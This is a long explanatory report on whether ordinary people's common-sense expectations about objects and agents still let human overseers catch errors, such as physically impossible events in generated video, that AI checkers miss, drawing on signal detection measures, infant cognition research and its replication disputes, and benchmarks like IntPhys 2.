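# Human common sense in the oversight of AI: which errors people still catch better than models, and for how long

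## What does it mean for human common sense to give an overseer an edge?

Human oversight of AI means having people check what an AI system produces or does, with the power to reject or correct the result or stop the system. Much of this work requires expert knowledge of code, medicine or law. Some of it requires only common sense that nearly every adult has, such as the expectation that solid things do not pass through each other or that people act for reasons. If AI systems lack these expectations, ordinary people can catch errors that an automated check misses. Whether people still catch such errors in late 2026 has to be measured, and the measurement is easy to get wrong.

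In one generated video, a robot's hand moves towards a tape dispenser that the text prompt described as extremely heavy. The dispenser stays still and the hand passes through it. Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of 439 generated robot clips for *PhysicsLENS*, and this one got the lowest mark for physical plausibility, 1 out of 4. Automated checkers often miss such errors. In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI models generated clips with clear physical glitches, and the models frequently labelled them realistic, even when objects passed through each other. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model, missed 74.4% of the flawed third-person clips and 90.1% of the flawed first-person clips. Untrained viewers were better at telling the flawed clips from real footage.

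An *overseer* is a person who checks what an AI system produces or does and can reject, correct or stop it. A *common sense prior* is an expectation about how the world works that a person brings to a case before looking at its evidence. For example, a person watching the tape dispenser already expects hands to be solid. Engineers who want a machine to make the same check often write such priors down. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) instructs an automated checker of robot plans to fault any plan that puts an object into a closed container without first opening it, or that grasps an object with another one on top. An *edge* is a measured advantage of people over a given AI checker in catching one type of error, when both have the same rate of false alarms.

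Common sense gives a human overseer an edge when people have a prior that the AI checker lacks, regardless of where the prior comes from. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) described a "start-up software" of intuitive physics (everyday expectations about how objects persist, move and collide) and intuitive psychology (expectations about what others want and believe), parts of which appear in infancy. They took no position on whether evolution or early experience produced it.

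A model that appears to lack a prior may still hold it internally, however. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Non-penetrating World Models*, studied video generators that let the viewer walk through walls. They found that the generators' internal activations already held enough information to predict the collision, but that this information had no effect on the finished video. For an overseer, a prior that doesn't affect the output is equivalent to a missing one, but it may be much easier for engineers to fix.

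### Why people check AI output

Human judgements enter at several points in a system's life. During training, judges state which of a model's outputs they prefer, and developers turn those preferences into the signal that shapes the model. An error that the judges overlook at this stage does more than slip through once, because training may then reward it. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists ways in which people distort the signal, among them limited attention, cognitive biases and "idiosyncratic priors". (So the same agenda that relies on human judgement counts priors as a source of error. Both can be true.)

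Before release, people decide whether a system's output is good enough and whether to trust an automated judge. Dai and colleagues had people label 269 videos to test four AI judges, and used two of the judges for their main results.

People also check AI systems while they run. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. Its example of real-time oversight is a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient. A developer who watches for a slow decline in accuracy over many patients is also doing oversight, but over a longer period. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. AISI also expects people to make the final decision when an automated filter calls for a disruptive action, such as halting an AI agent's work.

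In most of these places the alternative to a human check is now another AI. Organisations use one model to review another because generative systems produce work far faster than people can read it, as *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) observes. The useful comparison is therefore between a person and a particular AI checker, so it is not enough to show that people catch some errors.

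### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Two numbers describe any checker, human or machine. The *hit rate* is the share of real errors it flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs it flags. Neither means much alone; for example, a checker that flags everything has a perfect hit rate but is useless, because its flags don't distinguish bad outputs from good ones.

Signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed as a framework for human oversight, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

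d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve: z(p) is the point with a fraction p of the curve below it. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A checker with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56. Now suppose a checker flags 90% of outputs at random. It also catches 90% of the errors, but its false alarm rate is 90% as well, the two z values cancel, and d′ is 0. The same holds for any checker that flags sound and flawed work equally often, and flagging everything is just the extreme case. (At exactly 100% the z value is infinite, so analysts nudge such rates slightly inwards before they calculate.)

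The formula also shows why an edge has to be measured *at the same rate of false alarms*. A cautious checker with 70% hits and 2% false alarms has a d′ of about 2.58, practically the same as the checker with 90% hits and 10% false alarms. The two separate good work from bad equally well, but the cautious one uses a stricter *criterion*, the threshold for flagging work as bad. Comparing them on hit rate alone would show a 20-point gap that a change of instructions might well remove.

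AI checkers do differ in this way. Chen and colleagues had five language models audit restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error, and varied how much detail each recommendation gave about the care taken in making it. Judged only by the errors they caught, all five models would have seemed nearly flawless, since their pooled hit rates never fell below 99%. But as the accounts of care grew longer, the false alarm rate of the most susceptible model rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates of two Claude models barely changed.

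False alarms matter more when errors are rare, as they usually are in a deployed system. Suppose a checker catches 90% of flawed outputs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are flawed, it catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 990 sound ones, so about one flag in twelve is correct.

Zhang and colleagues report a simpler relative of d′ called Youden's J, which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. On first-person clips, their sixteen untrained viewers had a J of 48 to 62 points, depending on which generator made the clips, while the best AI model scored 9.8. On third-person clips, the viewers scored 25 to 37 points and the best model scored 19.1. The viewers' edge was modest on the third-person clips, which is a reason to doubt that everyone would notice such glitches. However, the viewers were supposed to call a clip realistic unless they saw a clear fault, which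 probably lowered their hit rate.

A model can correctly flag a clip as faulty but give the wrong reason. In one clip, a block of ice sprays water without cause and grows as it melts. Gemini 3.1 Pro blamed a shadow artifact that was not there. A hit rate counts that as a success, though an engineer who relied on the explanation would look in the wrong place.

### Which error, which model, under what conditions

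Most of the AI checkers are *vision-language models*, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. *Molmo2* (2026) describes the common design. A vision encoder cuts each picture into small patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers. A connector then pools these lists and converts them into "visual tokens", the format that a language model accepts, and the language model processes them alongside the words of the question. With video, the system usually takes in only a sample of frames, and as *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out, no encoder can recover an event that falls between them. Some designs also reduce each frame to as few as two tokens. Sampling more frames barely helped Gemini 3.0 Pro catch glitches when Zhang and colleagues tested it on first-person clips from one generator. At one, five and ten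 frames per second, it got a J of 3.7, 5.6 and 4.1 points, against 58.5 for people. They suspect that the encoder drops the fleeting details that give a glitch away. If so, later reasoning in words cannot recover them.

A claim that humans are better than models at catching errors needs to specify at least the type of error. Zhang and colleagues' viewers were good at spotting faults in how rigid objects move and soft ones deform, but weaker on optics and heat.

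A claim that people have an edge also needs to name the model they are compared with. The models in *Physion-Eval* date from around the start of 2026. In November, Dai and colleagues tested newer ones on generated videos in which the viewer might pass through an obstacle or see it vanish, taking the majority verdict of human labellers as the right answer. Of the 269 videos, 44 contained a violation. Claude Opus 5.5 caught 40 of the 44, and 78% of its flags were correct, which implies about 11 false alarms on the 225 videos without a violation.

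| AI checker | Hit rate | False alarm rate (derived) | d′ (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | about 5% | 3.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81% | about 1% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59% | about 5% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55% | about 4% | 1.8 |

Claude Opus 5.5's hit rate is ten points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but that lead disappears in d′, and with only 44 violations the remaining difference is noise. Both models are far ahead of the open models below them, so an overseer might add a lot to a check by Qwen3.8-27B and rather little to one by Claude Opus 5.5. The table cannot settle this, because people supplied the right answers and it therefore gives no error rate for them. Neither size nor generality decides how well a model detects violations. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialised detector that scored 93.3% on IntPhys 2, a test of possible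 and impossible events on which several general models performed near chance.

The way a check is set up can change the result as much as the choice of model. In *PhyDetEx* (2025), vision-language models caught more impossible events when the prompt told them that a clip was AI-generated, but they also wrongly flagged more plausible clips. The prompt seems to have made the models readier to call any clip impossible, rather than better at telling the two kinds apart. Milkey and colleagues came closer to improving that ability by changing the question. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.55 when asked outright whether a video was physically plausible, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of the clips. It scored 0.75 when asked about specific errors, such as objects vanishing or passing through one another. A human edge over the model with the first prompt could therefore shrink a great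 deal with the second, even though the model is the same.

A *human baseline* is the score of a sample of people on the same test items as the model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, asks that people and models get the same instructions, response format and tools. It proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that a baseline covering the whole world population, including babies, would make "human-level" easier for an AI to reach. Few studies come close to the DeepMind standard. Zhang and colleagues' untrained baseline, for example, consists of more than 12,000 judgements from only sixteen people.

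### Understanding, catching and improving

People who say that humans are "still better" at common sense may mean that humans understand something better, catch errors better, or improve the result when added to a process. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

The question in a test of understanding directs attention to the relevant thing, but catching an error requires someone to notice, unprompted, that there is anything to ask about. Qwen3-VL-32B did far better once the question named the faults to look for. People also miss errors that nobody has pointed out. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 participants completing programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes silently defective. Participants were often highly confident while they missed the silent defects. Some ran only generic checks, and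 some had evidence of the defect but misread it. Common sense about the physical world did not help them with these tasks. Real auditing can be even harder, and AISI worries about auditors who must stay alert for a rare failure in a stream of work that is nearly all fine.

An overseer can catch errors that the AI missed and still make the overall result worse by overruling correct outputs. Gaube and colleagues separate error detection from what they call synergy, where a person and AI together outperform either alone. A second checker adds little if it tends to miss the same cases as the first. Data on joint performance are scarcer than scores for models working alone. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) criticise AI evaluation for focusing mainly on how models perform alone.

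An overseer doesn't have to be more capable than the AI to have this edge. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones. One possible answer is that the weaker agent is better at catching a single type of error. For example, a person who could not have written a robot's control software may still be the one who notices the hand inside the tape dispenser.

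## What do infants expect of objects and people, and how secure are the findings?

Many of the expectations that let an adult notice a hand passing through a tape dispenser seem to appear in the first year of life. Psychologists have studied infants' expectations for four decades. Some of their findings have held up well, but other laboratories have failed to replicate some of the most famous ones.

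The best-known theory in this area is *core knowledge*, a proposed set of early-developing systems for representing objects, agents, number, space and social partners. Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core knowledge*, argue that the mind builds on a few such systems, each with its own principles and limits, rather than on one general learning device or hundreds of specialised ones. The object system represents objects as holding together, moving on connected paths and affecting each other only by contact. It can handle only about three objects at once. Adults can follow three or four moving objects, and monkeys show a limit of four, which is part of the reason for thinking that infants, adults and monkeys share the same system.

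Elizabeth Spelke's book *What Babies Know* (2022) extended the list to six systems: objects, places, number, geometry, agents and social beings. Her *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024) describes them as automatic, unconscious and active throughout life. If that is right, overseers can apply this knowledge without deciding to, but they may struggle to say why something looks wrong.

### How looking time can reveal an expectation

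Infants can't answer questions, so researchers infer what infants expect from how they behave. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months don't lift a cloth to get a toy they have just seen someone hide, and he concluded that for them the toy no longer exists. But lifting a cloth and then grasping a toy requires two coordinated actions, so perhaps the infants knew where the toy was but couldn't organise the search.

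Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, devised a test that needs only looking. Each infant first watched a wooden screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, with nothing behind it. The experimenters repeated this until the infant's looking time over three trials had dropped to half of its starting level or less. This step is called *habituation*. (In *familiarisation*, a looser version, every infant gets the same fixed number of trials.)

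The experimenters then put a yellow box behind the screen and alternated two test events. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, including the space where the box should have been, then came back to reveal the box intact. A one-way mirror and a second, identical screen created the illusion. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds. The observers who timed the looking couldn't see which event was playing.

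Infants who had forgotten the hidden box should have looked longer at the possible event, because its 120-degree swing was new and they had grown bored of the full swing. The 21 infants, about five and a half months old, instead looked longer at the impossible event (p = 0.0004). In a control experiment, 22 other infants saw the same two movements with the box off to one side, where it blocked nothing, and had no overall preference. In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) later found the same effect in four-and-a-half-month-olds and in those three-and-a-half-month-olds who habituated quickly.

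In the *violation of expectation* method, researchers show infants a possible and an impossible event and compare their reactions. In *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) review its history as defenders of the method. They stress that it can work without habituation. In a 1993 experiment with no earlier trials, four-and-a-half-month-olds saw a gloved hand release a box either on a platform or in midair beside it. The box stayed put in both cases, and the infants looked longer when it hung in the air. They showed no such preference when the hand kept hold of the box.

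In other controls, experimenters show infants how the trick could be done. In one study, five-and-a-half-month-olds watched a tall toy rabbit pass behind a screen with a window in its upper half. The rabbit never appeared in the window, though it was tall enough to, and the infants looked longer at this than at a short rabbit doing the same. Other infants first saw two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen. They then looked equally long at both events, as if they had worked out that neither tall rabbit needed to cross the window. This result is hard to explain if the tall-rabbit event simply looks more interesting.

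Still, looking time is a crude measure. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, point out that a longer look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that most tasks can't distinguish these. The results also describe groups rather than individual infants. The same infant may respond quite differently on another day, although Margoni and colleagues cite one study in which the infants who reacted most to a solidity violation at 11 months also reacted most to a support violation at 17 months. An effect at five months also doesn't show that the expectation is innate, since a five-month-old has already spent many hours watching objects.

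### Objects

*Origins of knowledge* (Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues, 1992) found that young infants reason about objects in line with *continuity* (objects move on connected paths, without jumps) and *solidity* (two objects can't occupy the same space at the same time). Their reasoning did not accord with gravity or inertia. In one experiment, infants two and a half months old reacted when an object seemed to have rolled through an obstacle behind a screen.

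*Early knowledge of object motion* (Spelke, Katz and colleagues, 1994) found a similar split. Infants of six and ten months inferred that a hidden object would follow a connected, unobstructed path, but infants of four and six months did not infer that it would keep moving smoothly, as inertia requires.

The finding on gravity seems to conflict with the one on the box in midair. Both could be true if young infants expect a released object not to hang in the air, but have no general idea of how things fall. Their understanding of support also becomes more detailed with age. According to Margoni and colleagues, infants from about six months react when a box rests against the side of a base with nothing beneath the box, or when only a sliver of its underside is on the base.

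The object system also has gaps that matter for judging generated video. It covers solid bodies, but Spelke and Kinzler report that infants have no comparable system for sand piles or liquids. It is also poor at tracking which object is which. Spelke describes an experiment in which two quite different objects took turns appearing from behind a single screen. When the experimenters removed the screen, infants were no more surprised to see one object than to see both. By the second year, children do treat a ball and a toy duck as two separate things. Overseers therefore probably rely on later learning to notice that a cup has turned into a different cup behind someone's arm.

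There is some evidence that the order in which these expectations appear still shows in adults. Margoni and colleagues describe online surveys in which adults rated drawings of the violations used with infants. An object passing through a barrier struck them as more interesting than a tall object disappearing inside a short container, which infants also detect later, though both events break the same principle. Adults were also much less surprised by a box stuck to the side of a base than by one floating free, presumably because glue or magnets could explain it. So an overseer might react strongly to a hand going through a wall and shrug at an object that fits where it shouldn't. (The surveys only asked how interesting a violation was once people were looking at it. They don't show how often people would notice one unprompted.)

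### Agents

Infants apply different principles to things that act than to other objects. According to Spelke and Kinzler, they expect agents to pursue goals efficiently. They don't expect agents to move only when something touches them, and they can treat something without a face as an agent.

Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiments on reaching are the standard evidence that infants see people's actions as directed at goals. An infant watches a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, and then the toys swap places. Infants look longer when the hand reaches for the other toy than when it reaches for the original toy in its new position, even though reaching for the original toy now requires a new path. They seem to have encoded which toy the hand was trying to reach. Infants don't interpret the movements of inanimate objects this way. Later researchers have used the task with infants of about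 seven months.

György Gergely and colleagues introduced the main test of efficiency in 1995, with one-year-olds. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, illustrate a later version. During habituation, an animated character jumps over a barrier to reach its goal. The barrier then changes so that the old high jump is no longer necessary. Infants look longer when the character repeats the old jump than when it takes a new, more direct path. As with the rotating screen, the surprising event contains the more familiar movement. (The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a test for comparing infants with AI models, uses animations in the same tradition.)

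The age at which infants pass a task depends heavily on the display. In one animated detour task, nine-month-olds succeeded and six-month-olds failed, but six-month-olds succeeded when the animation had richer depth cues.

### Number, places and social partners

The evidence on number concerns approximate quantity rather than counting. When researchers control for total area and similar cues, six-month-olds can distinguish two large sets if one is about twice the size of the other, so they can tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12. Adults can distinguish ratios as small as 1.15 to 1.3, depending on the task. The same kind of limit applies to sounds and actions. It also appears among the Munduruku, an Amazonian people with no exact number words beyond "three", who compare large sets as accurately as educated French adults do. In oversight, this means a person might see at once that a crowd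 has doubled between two shots, but would have to count to notice that 20 chairs had become 21.

In the classic experiments on places, researchers disorient young children in a room and then watch where they search for a hidden object. The children rely on the shape of the room. In some conditions they ignore a distinctive coloured wall, even though they could use it to work out exactly which way they were facing. In a rectangular room, diagonally opposite corners have the same shape, so a child who uses shape alone will confuse them. Adults use landmarks much more, but they fall back mainly on shape if a verbal or spatial task occupies them while they are disoriented.

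Spelke and Kinzler proposed social partners only as a possible fifth system. In their main experiment, six-month-olds watched films of two bilingual women, one speaking English and the other Spanish. Each woman spoke English for some infants and Spanish for others, so neither woman's face could explain the result. When both women smiled silently afterwards, infants from English-speaking homes tended to look longer at the one who had spoken English. Twelve-month-olds in Boston preferred a snack offered by an English speaker to one offered by a French speaker.

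This is weaker evidence for a core system than the work on objects. Spelke and Kinzler report that infants' preferences for faces of their own race vary with the faces around them. Israeli infants from African families, living among a mostly Caucasian population, had no consistent preference. Spelke's later account describes social beings as those who share experiences and form lasting relationships, whereas the 2007 paper was about telling one's own group from others. A preference for familiar-sounding people would also be a poor prior for an overseer to use.

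### Do infants react to impossibility or to novelty?

The most detailed attack on the rotating screen came from Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*. They wrote looking time as a baseline L plus or minus three effects. C_S is the effect of a change in the screen's movement since habituation, C_B is the effect of the box appearing or disappearing, and P is the effect of impossibility. Each effect counts as plus if the change or the impossibility is present and as minus if it is absent. A negative C_S means that the infant prefers the familiar movement. For the original experiment this gives:

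- Impossible event: L − C_S + C_B + P
- Possible event: L + C_S + C_B − P
- Difference: 2P − 2C_S

Infants will therefore look longer at the impossible event if its impossibility surprises them (P is positive), but also if they don't know what is possible and simply prefer the familiar swing (C_S is negative). Infants often prefer something familiar when they haven't finished taking it in.

To separate the two explanations, Bogartz and colleagues habituated three groups of 12 infants to different events and then tested all of them on the same four. Novelty and familiarity accounted for how long the infants looked, and whether an event was impossible made no further difference. In a second experiment with 52 infants, those shown three familiarisation trials were more likely than those shown seven to prefer the familiar swing.

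The original control experiment is a partial answer to this. With the box out of the way, neither event is impossible, so P cancels out and the difference is just −2C_S. A preference for the familiar swing should have shown up there too, and overall it didn't. However, on the first pair of trials, the infants who saw the full swing first did look longer at it. Familiarity may have contributed to the famous result, and I would not rely much on the rotating screen alone.

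Other critics proposed even simpler causes. Marshall Haith suggested that artifacts or brief afterimages might explain some of the results, and *Investigating looking and social looking measures* (Dunn and Bremner, 2016) cites both Haith and Leslie Cohen for the view that infants' looking reflects perceptual preferences. Dunn and Bremner's experiment gives this view some support. Six-month-olds looked longer both when an object was new and when someone had secretly switched it for another. Total looking time did not distinguish the two cases, but *social looking* increased more after the secret switch.

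Kunin and colleagues tested the novelty explanation on a much larger scale by pooling 76 studies of solid objects and single agents, with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. On average, infants looked 2.1 seconds (about 25%) longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, a small standardised effect of 0.29. They also looked longer at merely new sights than at familiar ones, with a similar effect (0.24).

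If the effects of new sights and unexpected events both came from a single response to novelty, the same conditions should strengthen or weaken both, but they didn't. Infants who had habituated more fully showed a bigger response to new sights, but no bigger response to unexpected events. The effect of unexpected events was also about the same whether or not the design made the expected event look newer. These results are a problem for Bogartz and colleagues' explanation, which depends on how thoroughly an infant has taken in the familiar event.

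The pooled estimate is probably somewhat too high. One test for publication bias found signs that small studies with weak results were missing, while another found none. Correcting for bias reduced the effect to 0.17 or 0.23, depending on the method, both clearly above zero. Many other papers lacked the data needed for the analysis, including several in which infants looked longer at the expected or familiar event. Even so, the analysis is the best evidence that infants react to impossibility itself. The small effect also helps explain the decades of dispute, because a study with the average sample of only 25 infants could easily miss it.

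### False beliefs and helpers

The meta-analysis did not cover two of the most striking claims, that infants understand when someone is mistaken and that they prefer those who help others.

In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds an actor who left a toy in one place, and the toy moved while she was away. Infants looked longer when she searched the toy's real location than when she searched where she had left it, as though they expected her to act on her false belief. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* notes another possible explanation, that infants predict the action from something simpler than a belief.

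A second line of evidence came from *anticipatory looking*, which records where children look before an agent acts. A 2007 experiment found that most 25-month-olds looked to where an agent with a false belief would reach. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* recounts that the experiment reported data from 20 children, ten in each condition. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to repeat the result with 48 two- to three-year-olds, and failed again in a preregistered study of 78 children aged 25 months. *Implicit Theory of Mind under realistic social circumstances measured with mobile eye-tracking* also cites failed replications of two other kinds of test, violation-of-expectation and interactive tasks.

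Defenders have positive results from several methods. Margoni and colleagues also cite a looking-time test of false belief that gave similar results in the American Midwest, a Salar community in China and a Shuar community in Ecuador, with children aged roughly 16 to 30 months. Hardly anyone disputes the verbal version of the task, in which children say where a mistaken character will look. Children pass it from about age four, and *Actions do not speak louder than words* describes decades of research confirming this.

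The work on helpers began with a puppet show, described in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015). A climber tried and failed to get up a hill, and one puppet bumped it up while another bumped it down. Infants of 6 and 10 months then reached for the helper more than for the hinderer. Critics replied that infants were drawn to whichever puppet they associated with the climber's bouncing. Hamlin ran new experiments that set bouncing against a social cue, and argued that infants' preference depends on whether the climber gazes towards its goal.

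Replications have gone badly. In a related show, in which one puppet helps to open a box, 75% of nine-month-olds originally chose the helper. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) describes two attempts to reproduce this result, which later researchers count as a failed replication. For *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone received detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, but 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper, the number expected by chance.

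The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant experiments across many laboratories. Its fourth project used one method in 37 laboratories and did not find the predicted preference for helpers. McMillan and colleagues, who include Hamlin, say they can't tell whether the phenomenon, the method or something else, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, explains the result. Large studies can still confirm an effect, as the consortium's first project did when it found, in 67 laboratories, that infants prefer the sing-song speech adults use with babies. The third project, *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026), also failed to find its predicted effect, but it studied the learning of abstract rules, so it provides little evidence about what infants expect of objects or agents.

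The preference for helpers may hold in a narrower form. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, published in July 2026, reports that 11-month-olds looked more at helpers. The study used a show involving a ball, which may produce a larger effect than the hill or the box, and it measured looking, which may be less noisy than reaching.

Margoni and colleagues argue that a replication might fail even if infants have the expectation, because infants may tire, see too many trials or fail to follow the display. Some of these explanations have experimental support. For example, six-and-a-half-month-olds overlooked a ball that was too wide for its container after four similar trials in which the ball did fit, but noticed the problem when the earlier trials were different. However, such explanations can be used to defend almost any claim if researchers turn to them only after a failure.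 The same problem affects the few experiments in which infants looked longer at the *expected* event, which Margoni and colleagues tentatively attribute to wariness, distress or divided attention. These explanations become convincing when researchers predict the pattern in advance and then find it.

### How far each principle can be trusted

The failed replications cast doubt on whether people track beliefs early in life and automatically, without a question to prompt them. They don't show that adults lack the ability. Any adult overseer can work out that a character who left the room doesn't know the toy has moved.

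In the table, "well supported" means that the effect appears in several experiments and the main objections have been adequately answered. "Contested" means that there are good positive results but also failed replications or a serious rival explanation. "Weakened" means that the largest direct test did not find the effect.

| Principle | Evidence in infants | Grade | AI error it would help a person notice |
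|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence: hidden objects still exist | Rotating screen from 3.5 months, plus many other designs | Well supported, though the rotating screen alone is contested | A cup vanishes after someone walks in front of it |
| Continuity: objects move on connected paths | Hidden-motion experiments at 6 and 10 months | Well supported | A ball jumps from one side of a room to the other |
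| Solidity: objects don't pass through each other | Obstacle experiments from 2.5 months | Well supported | A robot's hand passes through a tape dispenser |
| Support: unsupported objects fall | Box in midair at 4.5 months; finer distinctions from about 6 months | Well supported, but the starting age is contested | A plate stays in the air after the table moves away |
| Goal-directedness: agents act towards goals | Reaching experiments at about 7 months | Well supported | A caption says that someone wants the object they keep pushing aside |
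| Efficiency: agents take direct means | Barrier experiments within the first year | Well supported | A robot takes a long detour around nothing |
| False belief: people act on what they believe | Positive looking-time results from 15 months; repeated failures to replicate | Contested in infancy, secure from about age 4 | A character in a generated story acts on a secret that nobody told her |
| Preference for helpers | Early positive results; no effect across 37 laboratories | Weakened | A video summary describes someone who blocks another person as helping |

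## Do people notice physically impossible events that models miss?

In tests with staged clips of everyday objects, people noticed impossible events far more reliably than the AI models of 2025 did. In the main test, people judged 96% of the clips correctly and the best model 58%, where guessing scores 50%. Newer models have since done well at spotting related errors in generated video, so the gap has probably narrowed for the strongest ones. The tests are still useful for showing which kinds of physical error gave models trouble and, to some extent, why.

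### Two ways to test a model

One way to test a model's intuitive physics copies the violation of expectation method from infant research, with prediction error in place of looking time. The model processes the start of a clip and predicts what comes next, and researchers measure how far the prediction is from what the clip really shows. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, makes its predictions about an internal summary of the clip rather than about the pixels. The score is

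S = d(p(context), target)

where *context* and *target* are the model's summaries of the part it has processed and the part it has to predict, p is the predictor, and d is a measure of distance. If an impossible clip produces a larger error than a possible clip that is otherwise the same, the model passes that pair.

The other method is to show a vision-language model a clip, or frames sampled from it, and ask whether the events in it could happen. Which method researchers use usually depends on the kind of model, because V-JEPA 2 cannot answer in words on its own and a chatbot does not normally predict video.

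The two methods can disagree because a large prediction error, which can have several causes, like an infant's long look, only shows that a clip was hard to predict. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) demonstrated this in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* with animations of a sphere falling toward either a solid platform or a gap. The sphere either stopped at platform height, which is impossible over the gap, or kept falling, which is impossible through the platform. V-JEPA 2's average error was larger when the sphere stopped, over both the platform and the gap. It would therefore have passed a test with only gap clips and failed one with only platform clips.

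Hristov and colleagues also used separate clips to choose a single error threshold above which a clip would count as impossible. The threshold flagged about 69% of the possible clips as impossible, including every clip where the sphere landed and stayed on the platform. Changes unrelated to physics also affected the error. In another set of videos, replacing a clip with one frozen frame tended to raise the error, and recolouring the whole clip lowered it.

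A model can also get the right score from the wrong part of the picture. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation became visible, then compared the model's prediction error there with its error over the whole clip. They tested an early version of a small V-JEPA model that they had trained on head-camera footage from young children. The two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those, the whole-clip error gave the right answer and the error at the violation gave the wrong one.

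Asking a model has different weaknesses. Its answer can depend on the wording of the question, as it did when Milkey and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-32B about specific errors, or on habits the model picked up from text, so a model might have the relevant information and still answer wrongly. To check for this, researchers train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to read the answer from the model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

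### IntPhys 2

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to the same clips in *IntPhys 2*. They used Unreal Engine, software for building video games, to make 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each. The videos test permanence, continuity and solidity, as the infant experiments did, and also *immutability*, the principle that objects keep their shape and structure.

In every clip, something goes out of view. A cup rotates in front of an object, a sheet of fabric rises, or the camera turns away and comes back. To judge the clip, a viewer has to remember what was there before.

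The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. It should hit a brick and change course if there is one in the way, and otherwise roll straight on. The set shows both outcomes with the brick and both without it, so each outcome is possible once and impossible once. A model that calls every swerving ball impossible will be right on exactly half of the set, which is no better than guessing.

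Three people rated each clip on a scale from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible), and the majority view counted as the human answer. They had first watched ten clips of possible events to get used to the look of the animation. On the main set of 1,012 clips, the majority was right 96.4% of the time. V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5%, the best result for any model. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best vision-language model at 55.6%, and GPT-4o scored 53.8%. On a further 344 clips with realistic objects, complex backgrounds and a moving camera, people scored 92.4%, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.1%.

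If misses and false alarms were equally common, people's score on the main set would correspond to a d′ of about 3.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to about 0.3.

The table shows the 2025 scores by principle and camera type. The last column shows the highest score among the eight models in each row, which does not always come from the same model.

| Principle and camera | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | V-JEPA 2 | Best model |
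|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence, fixed | 100% | 64% | 60% | 64% |
| Permanence, moving | 99% | 59% | 57% | 68% |
| Immutability, fixed | 97% | 60% | 56% | 60% |
| Immutability, moving | 90% | 64% | 59% | 64% |
| Continuity, fixed | 99% | 55% | 58% | 65% |
| Continuity, moving | 94% | 55% | 75% | 75% |
| Solidity, fixed | 96% | 56% | 46% | 57% |
| Solidity, moving | 95% | 56% | 59% | 60% |

The highest model score, V-JEPA 2's 75% on continuity with a moving camera, probably overstates the model's ability. Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run for each cell of the results table. Each cell covers just over a hundred clips, so some of the best runs will have scored high by luck.

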